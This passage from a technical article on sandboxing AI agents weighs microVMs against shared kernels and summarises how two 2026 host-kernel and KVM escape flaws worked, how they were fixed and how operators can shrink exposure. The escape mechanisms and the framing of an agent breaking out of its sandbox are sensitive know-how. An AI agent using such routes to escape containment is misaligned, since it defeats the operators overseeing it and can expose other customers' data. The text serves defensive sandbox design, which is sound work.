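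For some tasks, a microVM is worth using despite these drawbacks, even if the agent isn't hostile. An agent that builds container images can run its own copy of Docker inside a microVM without needing the host's control socket. If the agent becomes root there or crashes the microVM's kernel, the other sandboxes keep running.

### Virtual machines can also fail

A microVM has its own kernel, but the host's kernel still runs the virtual machine and usually handles its network traffic. In October 2026, researchers disclosed PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999), a flaw in how the host's kernel handles that traffic. The bug was in ordinary networking code, outside both the virtual machine monitor and KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines.

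Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape* traces the bug to the host kernel's assumption that a packet's header wouldn't change after the kernel checked it. A virtual machine may leave a packet's checksum for the host to complete. The host's kernel checked the header first, but completing the checksum could change the header, so the kernel later used a length that it hadn't checked.

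Paulos Yibelo of pwn.ai found the flaw in a competition to break out of the sandboxes of the cloud provider Vercel. Gerke's *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel* ("Critical security vulnerability in the Linux kernel") reports that Yibelo could read about 32 bytes of host memory per packet on Vercel's production machines. The bug dates back to 2008. With the fix, which developers merged on 14 October, the kernel no longer writes the checksum into the header. The fix's author, Michael Tsirkin, called it an additional safeguard and expected a broader check of packet data to follow.

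Yibelo later gained full control of a host from inside Firecracker, the microVM software that Amazon developed and DeepSeek uses. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* reports that he ran Firecracker as root and without its jailer, which normally drops its privileges and confines it with namespaces, `chroot` and seccomp filters. Production systems are supposed to use the jailer, so the demonstration doesn't prove that the same attack would take over a properly configured host. Reading memory from Vercel's machines was still serious because a host's memory can contain other customers' secrets. Amazon said its own cloud services were unaffected.

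A second flaw, CVE-2026-99312, appeared in November. It affected hosts that had AMD processors and allowed nested virtualization, in which a virtual machine runs its own virtual machines. KVM kept using a table of memory addresses after freeing it, so root in a virtual machine could read and change the host's memory. According to TecAdmin's *CVE-2026-99312 KVM Escape & NoisyTCP CVE-2026-99288*, researchers read about 127 GB from a machine at the cloud provider DigitalOcean. The fix was in the stable kernels of 17 November, but Ubuntu was still preparing its update eight days later. Root.cz's *Chyba v KVM na procesorech AMD* (Czech for "A bug in KVM on AMD processors") recommends turning off nested virtualization until a fixed kernel is available.

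These cases weaken the argument for microVMs but don't overturn it. In a microVM, an agent that exploited GhostLock or the Unix socket flaw would attack the microVM's own kernel, where it often already has root. To reach the host, it would still need a bug in the much smaller body of code that serves virtual machines. A microVM is therefore a better starting point for untrusted code from many customers than a shared kernel with a filter.

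The operator can reduce the remaining exposure by removing devices and features that the agent doesn't need. For example, PwnEscape required a virtual network card. An agent that uses the proxy method described earlier could run without one, because it could reach the proxy through a virtual-machine socket. The host's code for those sockets could have bugs too, but the agent could no longer send arbitrary packets to the host's network code.

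Each of Reflection's sandboxes has a separate program that processes its network traffic, whether the sandbox uses gVisor or a microVM. The program contains gVisor's networking code and opens new connections for traffic that the rules permit. This keeps much of the work on untrusted packets out of the host's kernel, although the kernel may still handle them on their way to the program.
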